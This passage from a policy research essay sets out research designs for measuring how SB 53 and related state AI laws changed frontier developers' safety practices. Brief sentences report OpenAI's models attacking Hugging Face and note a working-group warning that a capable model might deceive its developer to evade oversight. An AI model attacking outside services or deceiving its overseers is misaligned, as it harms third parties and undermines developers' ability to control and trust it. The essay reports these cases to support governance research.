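Δ, the change in the gap before the law, is 2 here. If a is 1, the other half of the early rise was a difference in trends, and with M = 1 the range is 1 + 1 ± 1, or 1 to 3. If a is 2, the whole rise was anticipation and the estimate is exactly 3. A researcher who can show that at least half of the early rise was anticipation, and that none of it went the other way, can therefore raise the lower end of the range from −1 to 1, while the upper end stays at 3.

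The researcher can also find the smallest M at which the law might have had no effect. In this example, that M is 0.5 if none of the early rise was anticipation and 2 if at least half of it was, so the conclusion that the law had an effect is much harder to overturn in the second case.

All of this depends on evidence about how much developers anticipated the law. Fenaroli suggests studying the period between a policy's announcement and its start, and does so for Medicare Part D, an American drug-insurance programme that started two years after it was announced. SB 53 took effect only three months after it was signed, and a developer may not have released a major model in that time. Dated internal documents, such as a budget request from August 2025 that cites the bill, would be better evidence.

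### What earlier disclosure rules suggest about timing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was adopted in 2016 and became enforceable on 25 May 2018. It requires websites to explain how they use personal data and restricts that use. Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, scanned more than 6,500 popular websites in the EU's 28 countries about once a month.

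Half of the websites updated their privacy policies in the month before the deadline, despite having two years to prepare. About 15% had made no update since the law's adoption. Another 118 sites that had left their policies unchanged since early 2016 updated them in the month after the deadline.

The policies had been getting longer well before that rush. Their average length rose from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,044 in March 2018 and 3,603 in late May, so the last two months account for only 38% of the growth. If the GDPR caused all of the growth, a study with March 2018 as its baseline would miss most of the effect. But some policies might have grown without the GDPR, and the older figures come from Internet Archive copies of only part of the sample.

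Degeling and colleagues also checked what the websites did. In January 2018 the average site used 3.5 outside tracking services, and this did not change significantly after the deadline. Third-party cookies also stayed at about 5.4 per site. Automatic encryption of visitors' connections did become more common, spreading by 3.9 percentage points between early May and June, compared with an average of 1.9 points a month. But it had also spread unusually fast in two other months far from the deadline, so the GDPR may not have been the reason.

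Companies seem to have responded to another EU rule before it took effect. A directive passed in 2014 required large listed companies to report on social and environmental matters, starting with the 2017 financial year. Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022), in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, found that the companies covered increased their social-responsibility activities, starting before the directive took effect. A study that used 2016 as its baseline would have counted part of that increase as normal behaviour.

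The two studies concern different laws and companies, so they don't establish a general rule, but the difference makes sense. A company can rewrite a policy in a week, while changing its operations may require money, staff and several months. It may also want something good to report when reporting begins. Researchers studying SB 53 should therefore expect developers' documents to change close to 1 January 2026, and any changes in their practices to be spread over the preceding months.

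### The calendar of AI safety frameworks

Zhu's collection can be used to check when developers published their documents. The table shows how many of the 12 developers issued or revised a safety framework or companion document in each period.

| Period | Developers | Events |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 2 | Seoul summit |
| July–September 2024 | 1 | SB 1047 veto |
| October–December 2024 | 1 | |
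| January–March 2025 | 9 | Paris summit |
| April–June 2025 | 2 | |
| July–September 2025 | 2 | SB 53 amended and signed; EU Code published; EU duties begin |
| October–December 2025 | 2 | |
| January–March 2026 | 2 | SB 53 and South Korea's law take effect |
| April–June 2026 | 5 | |
| July 2026 | 2 | EU fines possible from 2 August |

The largest cluster of changes came around a voluntary deadline. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February, Google DeepMind on the 4th, G42 on the 6th, Microsoft on the 8th, Amazon on the 9th, xAI on the 10th, Cohere on the 11th and NVIDIA on the 17th. Eight of the 12 developers published or revised a framework that month, seven of them for the first time.

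This cluster is good evidence that developers can meet a publication deadline even when there is no legal penalty for missing it. It also makes it harder to estimate what developers would have done without SB 53, which Senator Wiener's office described as codifying these voluntary commitments. SB 53 took effect less than 11 months after the Paris summit, so researchers can't tell from the commitments what would have happened to the frameworks over several years without the law.

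On December 4, 2025, Anthropic issued a policy on reporting non-compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, and on December 19 it issued its Frontier Compliance Framework. xAI published a new framework on December 30, two days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's compliance framework and xAI's framework were explicitly meant to meet the law's requirements, so their timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

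But the number of developers publishing that month was not unusual. At least two issued or revised a document in six of the 12 months from August 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic did so in all but one quarter from late 2024 to mid-2026, so a publication from it in any given quarter is weak evidence that a law prompted it. The collection could also understate the response to SB 53. It covers only the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025, so it would miss a company that published its first framework because of the law.

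xAI's December document changed little of substance. Of 43 commitments in the August version, Zhu found that xAI had weakened one and strengthened three, and it had added five new ones. The revisions on either side were much larger. Between February and August 2025, xAI materially changed 27 of 42 commitments (64%), compared with 4 of 43 (9%) in December and 34 of 48 (71%) in June 2026. The revision closest to the legal date was therefore the smallest of the three, even though xAI had copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into it.

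SB 53 may have required little that xAI's August framework did not already contain, or xAI may have made its main changes in August because it anticipated the law. It may also have been responding to the EU's duties, or just finishing the document it started for Paris, since the February versions were labelled drafts. The timing is consistent with all of these explanations, because the August version appeared six weeks after the amendments to SB 53 and 18 days after the EU's duties began.

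### Why dates cannot separate overlapping laws

Eight legal dates fall between July 2025 and early August 2026. In 2025 they are 9 July (SB 53 amended), 10 July (EU Code published), 2 August (EU duties start) and 29 September (SB 53 signed). In 2026 they are 1 January (SB 53 takes effect), 22 January (South Korea's law takes effect), 27 March (New York's RAISE Act amended) and 2 August (EU power to fine starts). Of the 396 days from 1 July 2025 to 31 July 2026, 293 are within 30 days of at least one of these dates, so a document published on a random day in that period would have a 74% chance of appearing that close to one.

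Suppose SB 53 leads the average developer to add two practices as soon as it takes effect, and South Korea's law leads it to add one. Quarterly data would show an increase of three in early 2026, but the increase would be the same if California's law had led to all three and South Korea's to none, or the reverse. Only observations between 1 and 21 January, when SB 53 was in force and South Korea's law was not, could distinguish the two laws' effects. Few developers release a major model in any given three weeks, and any that released one in that period had probably finished most of its testing before January.

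A longer interval between two laws' effective dates is less useful for separating their effects if developers could see both sets of requirements coming at about the same time. The EU's duties began five months before SB 53 took effect, but the EU Code and SB 53's transparency duties became public within a day of each other. A developer that hired more safety testers that autumn could have been complying with European law, preparing for California's, or both.

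The five developers that published or revised documents between April and June 2026 could have been responding late to SB 53 or preparing for EU fines in August. OpenAI's governance framework, published on 28 May, covers both sets of rules, and xAI's June framework uses European terms. Neither explanation is clearly right for the whole group.

A model launch can produce the same break in the data as a law, because a developer may need to update its safety framework before it can release a more capable model. Anthropic published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 14 May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. It revised the policy twice in April 2026, the month it released the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

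The overlap will get worse in 2027. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January, so no event study could separate their immediate effects on a developer covered by both. California also has new audit laws, and WilmerHale notes that Connecticut and Virginia have similar ones, so a rise in outside evaluation that year could be due to any of several laws. To tell their effects apart, the researcher would need outcomes that only one law requires, not just more frequent measurements.

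## Comparing individual duties when developers helped shape the law

A researcher can also compare the duties within a law instead of comparing developers or dates. This helps with a problem that affects every other design. Developers influenced what SB 53 requires, and if a law requires what companies already do or plan to do, their practices will match it even if it has no effect on them.

Suppose the larger cafés already scrubbed their ovens every week and told the town council so, and the council then made weekly scrubbing compulsory. An inspector would find every large café scrubbing weekly both before and after the rule took effect. If the council had also meant to require a yearly visit from an outside hygienist, but dropped the idea when owners complained, the final rule would contain only what the owners were willing to do anyway.

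### How developers influenced SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Developers' practices can match a law for three reasons. Legislators may copy existing practice, companies may lobby to remove duties they dislike, or companies may support duties that burden their rivals more. The copying is well documented for SB 53, while claims about burdening rivals rest mostly on guesses about the companies' motives.

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its June 2025 report quoted Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, in which each company described how close its models had come to a risk threshold. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited those two passages when it amended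 SB 53 to make developers publish their thresholds, and called such thresholds "ubiquitous". Anthropic later wrote in a letter of support that the bill "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

The bill was strictest in July. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee added requirements, including outside audits, despite renewed objections from technology companies. Amendments in late August and early September removed or softened many of them.

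| Subject | July draft, as the committee amended it | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yearly independent audit from 2030 | None |
| Revenue cutoff | $100 million, with no duties below it | $500 million for the fuller duties; basic report below it |
| Risks from internal use | Assessments published online | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
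| Outside testers | Time and extent of their access, their independence and any limits on them | Summary of how far they took part |
| Shutdown | Disclose whether the company can promptly shut down its models | None |

In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but it did not record who had asked for which change. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the edits followed discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Senator Wiener held talks with the trade group TechNet. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer. The newspaper's later article, *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion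 of whistleblower protections*, reported that a legislative committee had also withheld any records of direct communication with Wiener's office.

The higher revenue cutoff doesn't look like a simple concession to the bill's opponents. The committee had linked the original $100 million cutoff to a proposal that Anthropic published nine days before the July hearing. In September the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group objected to using company size at all, arguing that a small company such as DeepSeek can build a risky model. The governor's working group had given the same warning, so the argument has some merit. But applying the duties to small companies would also have raised costs for competitors of the trade groups' largest members.

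Anthropic was the only large developer to endorse SB 53 publicly. It argued that without the law, companies could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A critic could reply that Anthropic already published a framework and long system cards, so the law would burden it less than its rivals. Anthropic also praised the exemptions for smaller companies. This makes it less likely that it wanted to burden start-ups, but it could still have wanted to burden its main rivals, which are large.

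The other developers were less supportive of the bill. Google took no public position, and Meta launched a political fund to oppose AI regulation. OpenAI lobbied against the bill and asked California to accept compliance with federal or international rules instead. It also warned Newsom about the cost of regulation to small companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

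In August 2026, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing, and stricter cybersecurity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI said it wanted to raise standards across the industry. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, pointed out that such rules could form a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought they might be needed anyway. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If California now made those safeguards compulsory, some developers would have to adopt them for the first time, but OpenAI would already be using them.

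New York's law also became weaker. The version that passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says it would also have required developers to report the escape of model weights or a critical failure of their controls. When California enacted SB 53, the San Francisco Public Press suggested that New York's bill might have withstood lobbying better.

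Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the earlier text and replaced it with most of California's, including the finding that major developers already publish frameworks. A shared text makes it easier for companies to comply in both states. Hochul's objection doesn't fully explain the rewrite, because legislators could have defined "unreasonable risk" more precisely instead of removing the ban.

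### Making each duty the unit

The researcher lists every duty that appeared in the final law or an earlier draft, then counts how many developers already followed the related practice. July 2025 is a sensible baseline because SB 53 contained no transparency duties before then. SB 53's duties mostly concern disclosure, so the researcher has to identify the safety method behind each one and measure its use.

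| Group | Example from SB 53 | Practice to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Already universal, or nearly so | Publish risk thresholds | Testing models against thresholds |
| Practised by some | Summarise outside evaluators' involvement | Outside testing before release |
| New | Send the state summaries of internal-use assessments | Assessing risks from internal use |
| Dropped in drafting | Disclose whether the company can shut down its models | Having a tested shutdown procedure |

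These classifications are provisional. A duty can also belong to different groups for different developers, so the researcher should record its status separately for each one.

The estimate is the change on new duties minus the change on dropped duties:

effect = (N₁ − N₀) − (D₁ − D₀)

N is the percentage of developers that follow the practices the new duties require, and D is the percentage that follow the practices the dropped duties would have required. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the law. In this invented example, each figure is an average over several duties.

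| Group of duties | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already universal | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Practised by some | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| New | 10% | 50% | +40 |
| Dropped in drafting | 10% | 25% | +15 |

The estimated effect is (50 − 10) − (25 − 10) = 25 percentage points. This assumes that without the law, the new practices would have spread by 15 points, as the dropped ones did.

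This comparison can be made using only developers the law covers. Both groups of practices come from the same companies, so differences in the companies' wealth, location or models can't by themselves explain why one group spread faster than the other. An industry-wide scare that raised adoption of every practice by 15 points wouldn't change the difference between the groups either.

Sorting the duties also prevents copied ones from hiding an effect. Suppose every developer already followed seven of a law's ten duties, and the other three were new. If adoption of the three new practices rises by 40 percentage points and the rest stay at 100%, the average increase is only 12 points. A study using that average would make the law look weak, mainly because adoption could not rise for most of its duties.

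A copied duty can still have an effect by keeping developers from dropping a practice. If Anthropic is right about competition, some safety practices that were universal in 2025 would have become rarer without SB 53. The practices the law covers would then stay at 100% while similar voluntary ones declined. If the voluntary ones fell from 100% to 80%, the same calculation would give (100 − 100) − (80 − 100) = 20 points, even though the covered practices did not change.

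Outside testing could provide such a comparison, because SB 53 makes large developers report outside testers' involvement but not how much time the testers had. If developers keep using outside testers but give them less time, the law may be protecting only the part of the practice that developers must report.

### Whether dropped duties are a fair comparison

The calculation assumes that the practices behind new and dropped duties would have spread equally without the law. This is doubtful, because legislators may have dropped the duties developers were least willing to accept.

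Suppose that without the law, the practices behind the new duties would have spread by 30 points because they were cheap and companies already planned them. The practices behind the dropped duties would have spread by only 15. The law's true effect is then 40 − 30 = 10 points, not 25. In general:

estimate = true effect + (n − d)

Here n is how far the practices behind the new duties would have spread without the law, and d is the same figure for the dropped duties. The drafting history suggests that n could well be larger than d. In July the committee added a duty to publish thresholds, which developers already used, and that duty survived. It also added a duty to hire an auditor, which was dropped and would have cost companies more and exposed them to outside judgment.

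A researcher can reduce this bias by pairing duties that cost about the same and concern the same subject. Outside tests and outside audits would be a poor pair because an audit covers much more of the company. A better pair might be the thresholds and the reasoning behind a decision to release a model. The July draft would have made developers disclose both, but the final law requires only the thresholds. The researcher could also check whether the two practices were spreading at the same rate in 2024 and early 2025, before either duty appeared in a bill.

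It would help to know why legislators dropped each duty. In July the committee delayed audits until 2030 because there were too few qualified auditors. If legislators later removed the audit duty for the same reason, its removal would be weaker evidence that developers were unwilling to accept audits than if a company had threatened to fight the bill over them. There is no public record of who made the edits, so nobody outside the talks can be sure why the duty was removed.

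### Duties that developers opposed

Duties that became law despite developers' objections are better candidates for the "new" group than duties they welcomed, because companies rarely fight a rule that requires something they already plan to do. The trade groups' September letter gives a partial list. They objected to quarterly summaries on internal use, explanations for redactions, special whistleblower protections and the inflexible 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. All four duties became law, although legislators had already narrowed the whistleblower protections by excluding contractors. The groups also wanted developers to have 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty.

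Besides objecting to the cost, the trade groups warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the internal-use summaries from the state, and that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. They also considered a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

An objection to a duty is still weak evidence that the practice was new. A company may already assess the risks of internal use every month and oppose the duty only because it doesn't want to send the results to the state. TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce also represent many businesses that will never train a frontier model. A developer's own letters and budget requests would be much better evidence of what it planned to do.

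Lawmakers can also return to dropped duties quickly. Edinger (2026) reported in June, in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, that Illinois legislators had passed a bill requiring yearly independent audits. A developer that hired an auditor after that could have been preparing to comply with the bill, so audits provide a clean comparison for at most the first five months of 2026. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul had said New York could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which gave developers a legal reason to work on shutdown procedures too.

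The reporting of model-weight thefts in which nobody gets hurt can serve as a comparison for longer. Drafts of the California and New York laws would have required such reports, but the final laws don't, and Illinois uses the same narrow definition of an incident. Such thefts are probably rare, though, and researchers can't observe whether a company reports them if it has had none.

There are also few duties to compare. With four new and four dropped, there are 70 ways to choose which four to call new, so the smallest possible p-value in a permutation test is 1/70, or about 0.014. This is lower than the minimum of 1/9 for a study with eight covered developers and one uncovered. However, the test assumes that the duties are independent, and one newly hired head of safety might introduce several of the practices at once. It also assumes that duties were kept or dropped arbitrarily, and the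 drafting history gives good reason to doubt that.

### Risks from models used inside the company

The duty to assess and report risks from internal use is probably the best place to look for an effect of SB 53. It covers work that developers otherwise have little reason to show anyone, and the trade groups opposed the reporting requirement even after legislators made the reports confidential.

The committee wanted this duty because the most serious risks may appear before a company releases a model. The working group had pointed out that a capable model might deceive its developer to evade oversight. The July draft required developers to describe how they tested for such risks, set a schedule in days and publish their assessments on that schedule. In the final law, the confidential summaries need only cover "any assessment" the company makes. Under this wording, a company that makes no assessment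 seems to have nothing to summarise, although it could still be breaking its own framework.

Some frameworks covered internal use before the bill did. OpenAI's rule on safeguards for large-scale internal use, the one at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, dates from April 2025, three months before the duty was added to SB 53. Google DeepMind also had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which would mostly happen inside the company, before the law took effect. For these two companies, the duty therefore seems to have partly copied existing commitments.

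OpenAI's current commitments on loss of control and Anthropic's current commitments on misaligned systems and automated research are also relevant to internal use. But they don't show how often staff assess internal use, or whether an assessment has ever led them to restrict a model.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how all the large developers' frameworks covered internal use before and after the law. Zhu's collection of 43 framework files, together with the companies' separate compliance documents, would be a good starting point. A coder could record whether each version requires an assessment before internal use, how often staff must repeat it, and who can stop the use of a model.

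The comparison of practices could look like this. Suppose that two of eight covered developers assessed internal-use risks before July 2025, and six did so by June 2026. Over the same period, the number with a tested shutdown procedure rose from two to three. The estimate is:

(6 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 3

The law would appear to have led three more developers to assess internal use. A shutdown procedure is a reasonable comparison because it also guards against loss of control and SB 53 does not require it. Ending the comparison in June excludes most responses to the Hugging Face attack, which gave every developer a reason to examine its internal models. It also avoids Hochul's remarks about a kill switch, but leaves only about two quarterly summaries per developer. With only eight companies, one wrong date would change the estimate by a third.

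For each developer, a researcher still needs the date of every internal-use assessment, the models it covered and any decision that followed. California's Office of Emergency Services may already hold some of this in the confidential summaries. It could publish a count of developers that had begun such assessments before July 2025 without naming them, but the yearly report that SB 53 requires from it covers only critical safety incidents. New York's office will have more latitude, because its yearly reports, which start in 2028, may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

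### What New York's start date can test

Researchers can't detect a further effect from most of New York's law when it begins on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's framework and transparency-report duties as identical to California's. The wording differs slightly, since New York requires a framework to describe its subjects "in detail".

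The shared duties can instead serve as the comparison group. A researcher would measure the change in practices covered only by New York's duties, then subtract the change in practices covered by both states' duties. If outside testing, a shared duty, rose by 10 points in early 2027 and a practice specific to New York rose by 30, the estimated effect of the New York duty would be 20 points.

Differences in enforcement complicate this comparison. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. New York's penalties for repeat violations are also higher than California's. A company that had neglected its framework under California's law might start following it because of New York's. Changes in compliance with the shared duties would then partly reflect New York's enforcement,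 and subtracting them would understate the effect of New York's law.

The shorter deadline for incident reports is the New York addition most likely to change how a company works. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make sure their staff can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time. A company might need people on call at weekends and a clear rule on who decides.

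Official reports will probably be too rare to measure this because the definition of an incident is narrow. A researcher could instead use developers' internal logs to measure the time between the first alert and the decision on whether to report, including alerts that turned out not to qualify. If the median fell from six days in 2026 to two in 2027, the deadline would be a plausible cause. Illinois's law would be another, since it starts on the same day and Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes it as modelled on California's and New York's. The estimate would therefore measure the combined effect of the two states' laws.

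New York also has more control over the timing of internal-use summaries, because its office must agree to any schedule other than quarterly. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that developers consider negotiating for fewer summaries. If a company reports yearly to California but New York requires quarterly reports, a researcher could check whether its staff make assessments more often or just divide the same work into four documents.

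The ownership filings are unlikely to change any safety method. Private companies, for example, must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the business. But the office must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed, which will help researchers work out who is covered. A company that files accepts that it exceeds both cutoffs, so researchers will no longer have to rely only on estimates of its computing power. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened in November.

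The New York office has broad power to make rules, which California's Office of Emergency Services lacks, and those rules may eventually provide a better test than the law itself. A rule that took effect in September 2027, for example, would introduce one duty on its own date, months after the New York and Illinois laws. Companies' comments on a proposed rule could also leave a record of who wanted it and who objected, which the negotiations over SB 53 did not. The New York office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, so such a rule may take some time.

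## Interviews and stated reasons

The designs described so far use comparisons, such as with smaller companies, earlier years or duties that legislators dropped, to estimate what developers would have done without SB 53. An interviewer can ask developers directly. In the café example, an owner may still have a cleaning firm's quote from before anyone proposed the rule. For that café, the quote would be better evidence of what the owner would have done without the rule than any comparison with its neighbours.

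Staff know only part of what their company would have done without the law. The head of an evaluation team may remember that in June 2025 the company had no plan to assess its internal models, but nobody can say for certain whether it would have made one anyway a year later, after the attack on Hugging Face. Interviews are therefore most useful for decisions that developers made soon after they learned of the law.

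### Whom to interview and what to ask

The researcher should start with a list of dated changes in practice, along with some practices that stayed the same. Asking staff for examples of the law's influence would produce a list of successes.

Evaluation and security staff know what changed in the developer's safety methods. Lawyers know what the company thought it had to do, and policy staff know when it began to expect a law. The manager who approved the spending is the best source on what the company would not have funded without the law. Former employees may speak more freely, and outside testers can independently confirm dates and access.

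Interviewing six people at each of eight covered and three uncovered developers would take 66 interviews, plus those with outside testers. That is a large study for this field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, and the 106 that used interviews had an average of 27 participants.

| Question | What the answer helps to establish |
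|---|---|
| When did you start this test, and what did you do before? | Whether the practice changed at all |
| Who first proposed it, and when? | Whether the idea is older than the bill |
| What did it replace, and what did it cost? | Whether the company changed more than its paperwork |
| What would have happened if managers had refused the money? | What the company would otherwise have done |
| Which planned tests did you postpone or drop that year? | Whether compliance displaced other safety work |
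| Which outside events affected the decision? | Whether staff mention the law unprompted |
| Did any of the events on this list matter? | Whether they credit the law when prompted |

The interviewer should not name SB 53 before the last question, because people who know that a study is about a law tend to look for its influence. The last question could list possible influences, including several laws, customers' requests, safety incidents and one event that came too late to have had an effect. For a test that began in early 2025, that event could be the Illinois law, which legislators passed in 2026. If many people credit the Illinois law, their other answers deserve less trust.

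Interviewers should support each claim with a dated document, as in the reconstruction of past practices, and record when there is none. They should also ask the company's lawyers whether it considers itself covered by the law. As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only one publicly known large frontier developer, OpenAI (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*), though Anthropic had already published a framework for complying with SB 53.

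Researchers should ask staff at uncovered developers the same questions. If uncovered developers began the same test in the same month as covered developers, because of the same incident, SB 53 becomes a less likely explanation for the covered developers' change. The answers may also reveal spillover, such as copying from a covered developer's published framework.

Memories fade, so it is better to ask developers about their plans before a law exists. One study that Deng and colleagues reviewed interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023. Researchers could do something similar for any rules that New York's new AI office writes, by recording what each developer plans to do before the office proposes a rule and interviewing them again a year after it takes effect. It is too late to do this for SB 53.

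### Process tracing

Process tracing is a way to judge whether one event caused another in a single case. The researcher asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the law had caused the change, and how likely it would be if something else had. The more these two probabilities differ, the more the evidence helps the researcher decide between the two explanations.

Suppose a developer began assessing the risks of its internal models in November 2025. Before looking at any evidence about this developer, a researcher assigns a probability of 0.3 that SB 53 was the cause, meaning the company would not have started then without the law. During the interviews, the researcher obtains an October email in which the executive who approved the budget wrote that the company would have waited another year if California had not acted.

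Few executives would write such an email even if it were true, so the researcher gives it a probability of 0.3 if the law was the cause. If the law was not the cause, the email is much less likely, say 0.03. Bayes' rule then gives the updated probability:

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.03) = 0.09 / 0.111 = 0.81

Finding the email raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.81. Searching for it without finding it would lower the probability only to 0.24, because such an email probably wouldn't exist in either case.

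Political scientists distinguish four kinds of test by how much the researcher learns from a pass and from a failure. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each row starts again from 0.3.

| Test | Example | Probability if the law was the cause | Probability if it was not | Updated probability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A manager remembers colleagues discussing SB 53 that autumn | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
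| Hoop | Staff first proposed the assessments after the July 2025 amendments | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | The executive's email | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Doubly decisive | The company wrote one plan in case the bill passed and another in case it failed, and only the first includes the assessments | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

A claim must pass a hoop test to remain plausible. This one would fail if staff had proposed the assessments in March 2025, before the July amendments. Passing would prove little, because many other things happened after July. The two plans would nearly settle the question either way, but a company may never have written them.

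Researchers should report how much the result depends on the starting probability. With the same email, a starting probability of 0.1 rises to 0.53 and one of 0.5 rises to 0.91. Researchers could take the starting probability from one of the other designs, for instance by using how often developers not covered by the law adopted the same practice.

Pieces of evidence count separately only if they are independent. A second document as informative as the email, written by someone who had not seen it, would raise the probability from 0.81 to 0.98. A colleague who had read the email and repeated its contents would add almost nothing. This is a good reason to interview people separately and ask how they know what they report.

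The method estimates the probability that the law caused one change at one company. To estimate a total, the researcher can trace a random sample of changes and add up the probabilities. If five changes have probabilities of 0.81, 0.45, 0.24, 0.04 and 0.02, the sum is 1.56, so the law probably caused one or two of them.

### Reasons to doubt the answers

Companies have reasons both to exaggerate a law's influence and to deny it. A company's lawyer might say that SB 53 prompted a new test to show the state that the company takes compliance seriously. A lobbyist might say the same to argue that California needs no stricter law. But saying so also admits that the company did not run the test before, and some companies would rather get credit for acting voluntarily. Because the bias can go either way, researchers can't discount every answer by the same amount.

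Employees can also be strategic in what they write in internal documents. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, staff frequently cited the risk of regulation to win support for work on responsible AI. An engineer who has wanted a test for years may cite SB 53 in the budget request because managers listen to legal arguments. The request overstates the law's influence if the managers would have approved the test anyway, but if the legal argument changed their minds, the law was a cause even though the engineer had other motives. Researchers therefore need to interview the person who approved the request as well as the person who wrote it.

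Executives may use the same argument when they justify spending to a board. If this raises the probability of the October email when the law was not the cause from 0.03 to 0.1, the updated probability that the law was the cause falls from 0.81 to 0.56.

People also misremember without meaning to. After a year of compliance training, an employee may sincerely remember a test that predates the law as a response to it. Another may feel that the company would have done the right thing without the law. Dated documents help researchers check both kinds of account.

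Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, found three responses to legal requirements that would work well as codes for interview answers. In a workshop they ran at a start-up, about ten people in development and related roles discussed 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act. The staff said their current work was already enough for some requirements. Others matched what they wanted to do for the product, and the rest seemed to them like administrative overhead.

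If a developer says it already did what a law requires, that suggests the law changed nothing. Calling a requirement overhead suggests that it changed only paperwork, although people sometimes dislike a rule that does change their work. Requirements that match a company's own plans are the hardest to judge, because the law may have made the company act sooner. For these, the interviewer should ask when the company had planned to make the change as well as when it made it.

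Jarvers was both the start-up's AI governance officer and a researcher, which gave the study access that outsiders rarely get. His role may also have made colleagues more polite about the rules. To limit this, an outside researcher helped run the workshop, and Papakyriakopoulos, who was independent of the company, reviewed the design. A frontier developer could allow a similar study but would probably want to approve what the researcher published.

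Refusals can matter more than any of these biases. Suppose a researcher invites 20 people, eight agree to talk, and six of the eight (75%) say the law changed their work. Among all 20, the share who would say so could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the 12 who refused would agree, to 90%, if all of them would. Former employees are often easier to reach, but those who left unhappy may be the most willing to talk, and some may have signed agreements that restrict what they can say.

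### What existing interview studies cover

No published study appears to have interviewed frontier developers' staff about the effect of SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. The review by Deng and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft Research, covers papers published up to August 2025, the month before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Most of its detailed findings concern fairness, transparency and documentation rather than catastrophic risk.

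In the review, European participants often traced their awareness of these issues to the EU's data protection law, while those in America and Britain more often mentioned company policies and public debate. A few studies covered finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. Companies in these fields often formally required fairness testing, but rarely gave staff systematic support or assigned people with the expertise to do it. If developers respond to SB 53 in the same way, an interviewer who asks only whether a developer requires a test will overestimate the law's effect.

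Recent studies of the EU AI Act are small, and most concern ordinary software companies:

- *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 practitioners. Most of their organisations were still in the early stages of preparing and relied on manual checklists. Nearly half of the respondents (47%) spent less than ten hours a month on compliance. Legal liability worried 80% of them and damage to reputation worried 67%.
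- *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) used a survey and interviews with 11 practitioners to evaluate a 12-item guideline for software teams. It tested whether the guideline was practical, not whether the law had changed anything.
- *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports from industry interviews that nobody clearly owned AI governance in many companies. They tended to deal with risks only after a problem arose, and relied on suppliers' claims of compliance that often lacked verification.

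These companies differ from OpenAI or Google in size and the risks they handle, so the percentages would not carry over. The studies also lack a comparison with companies the law didn't cover, but they show that staff will answer questions about compliance when their employer allows it.

### Legal protection for people who speak

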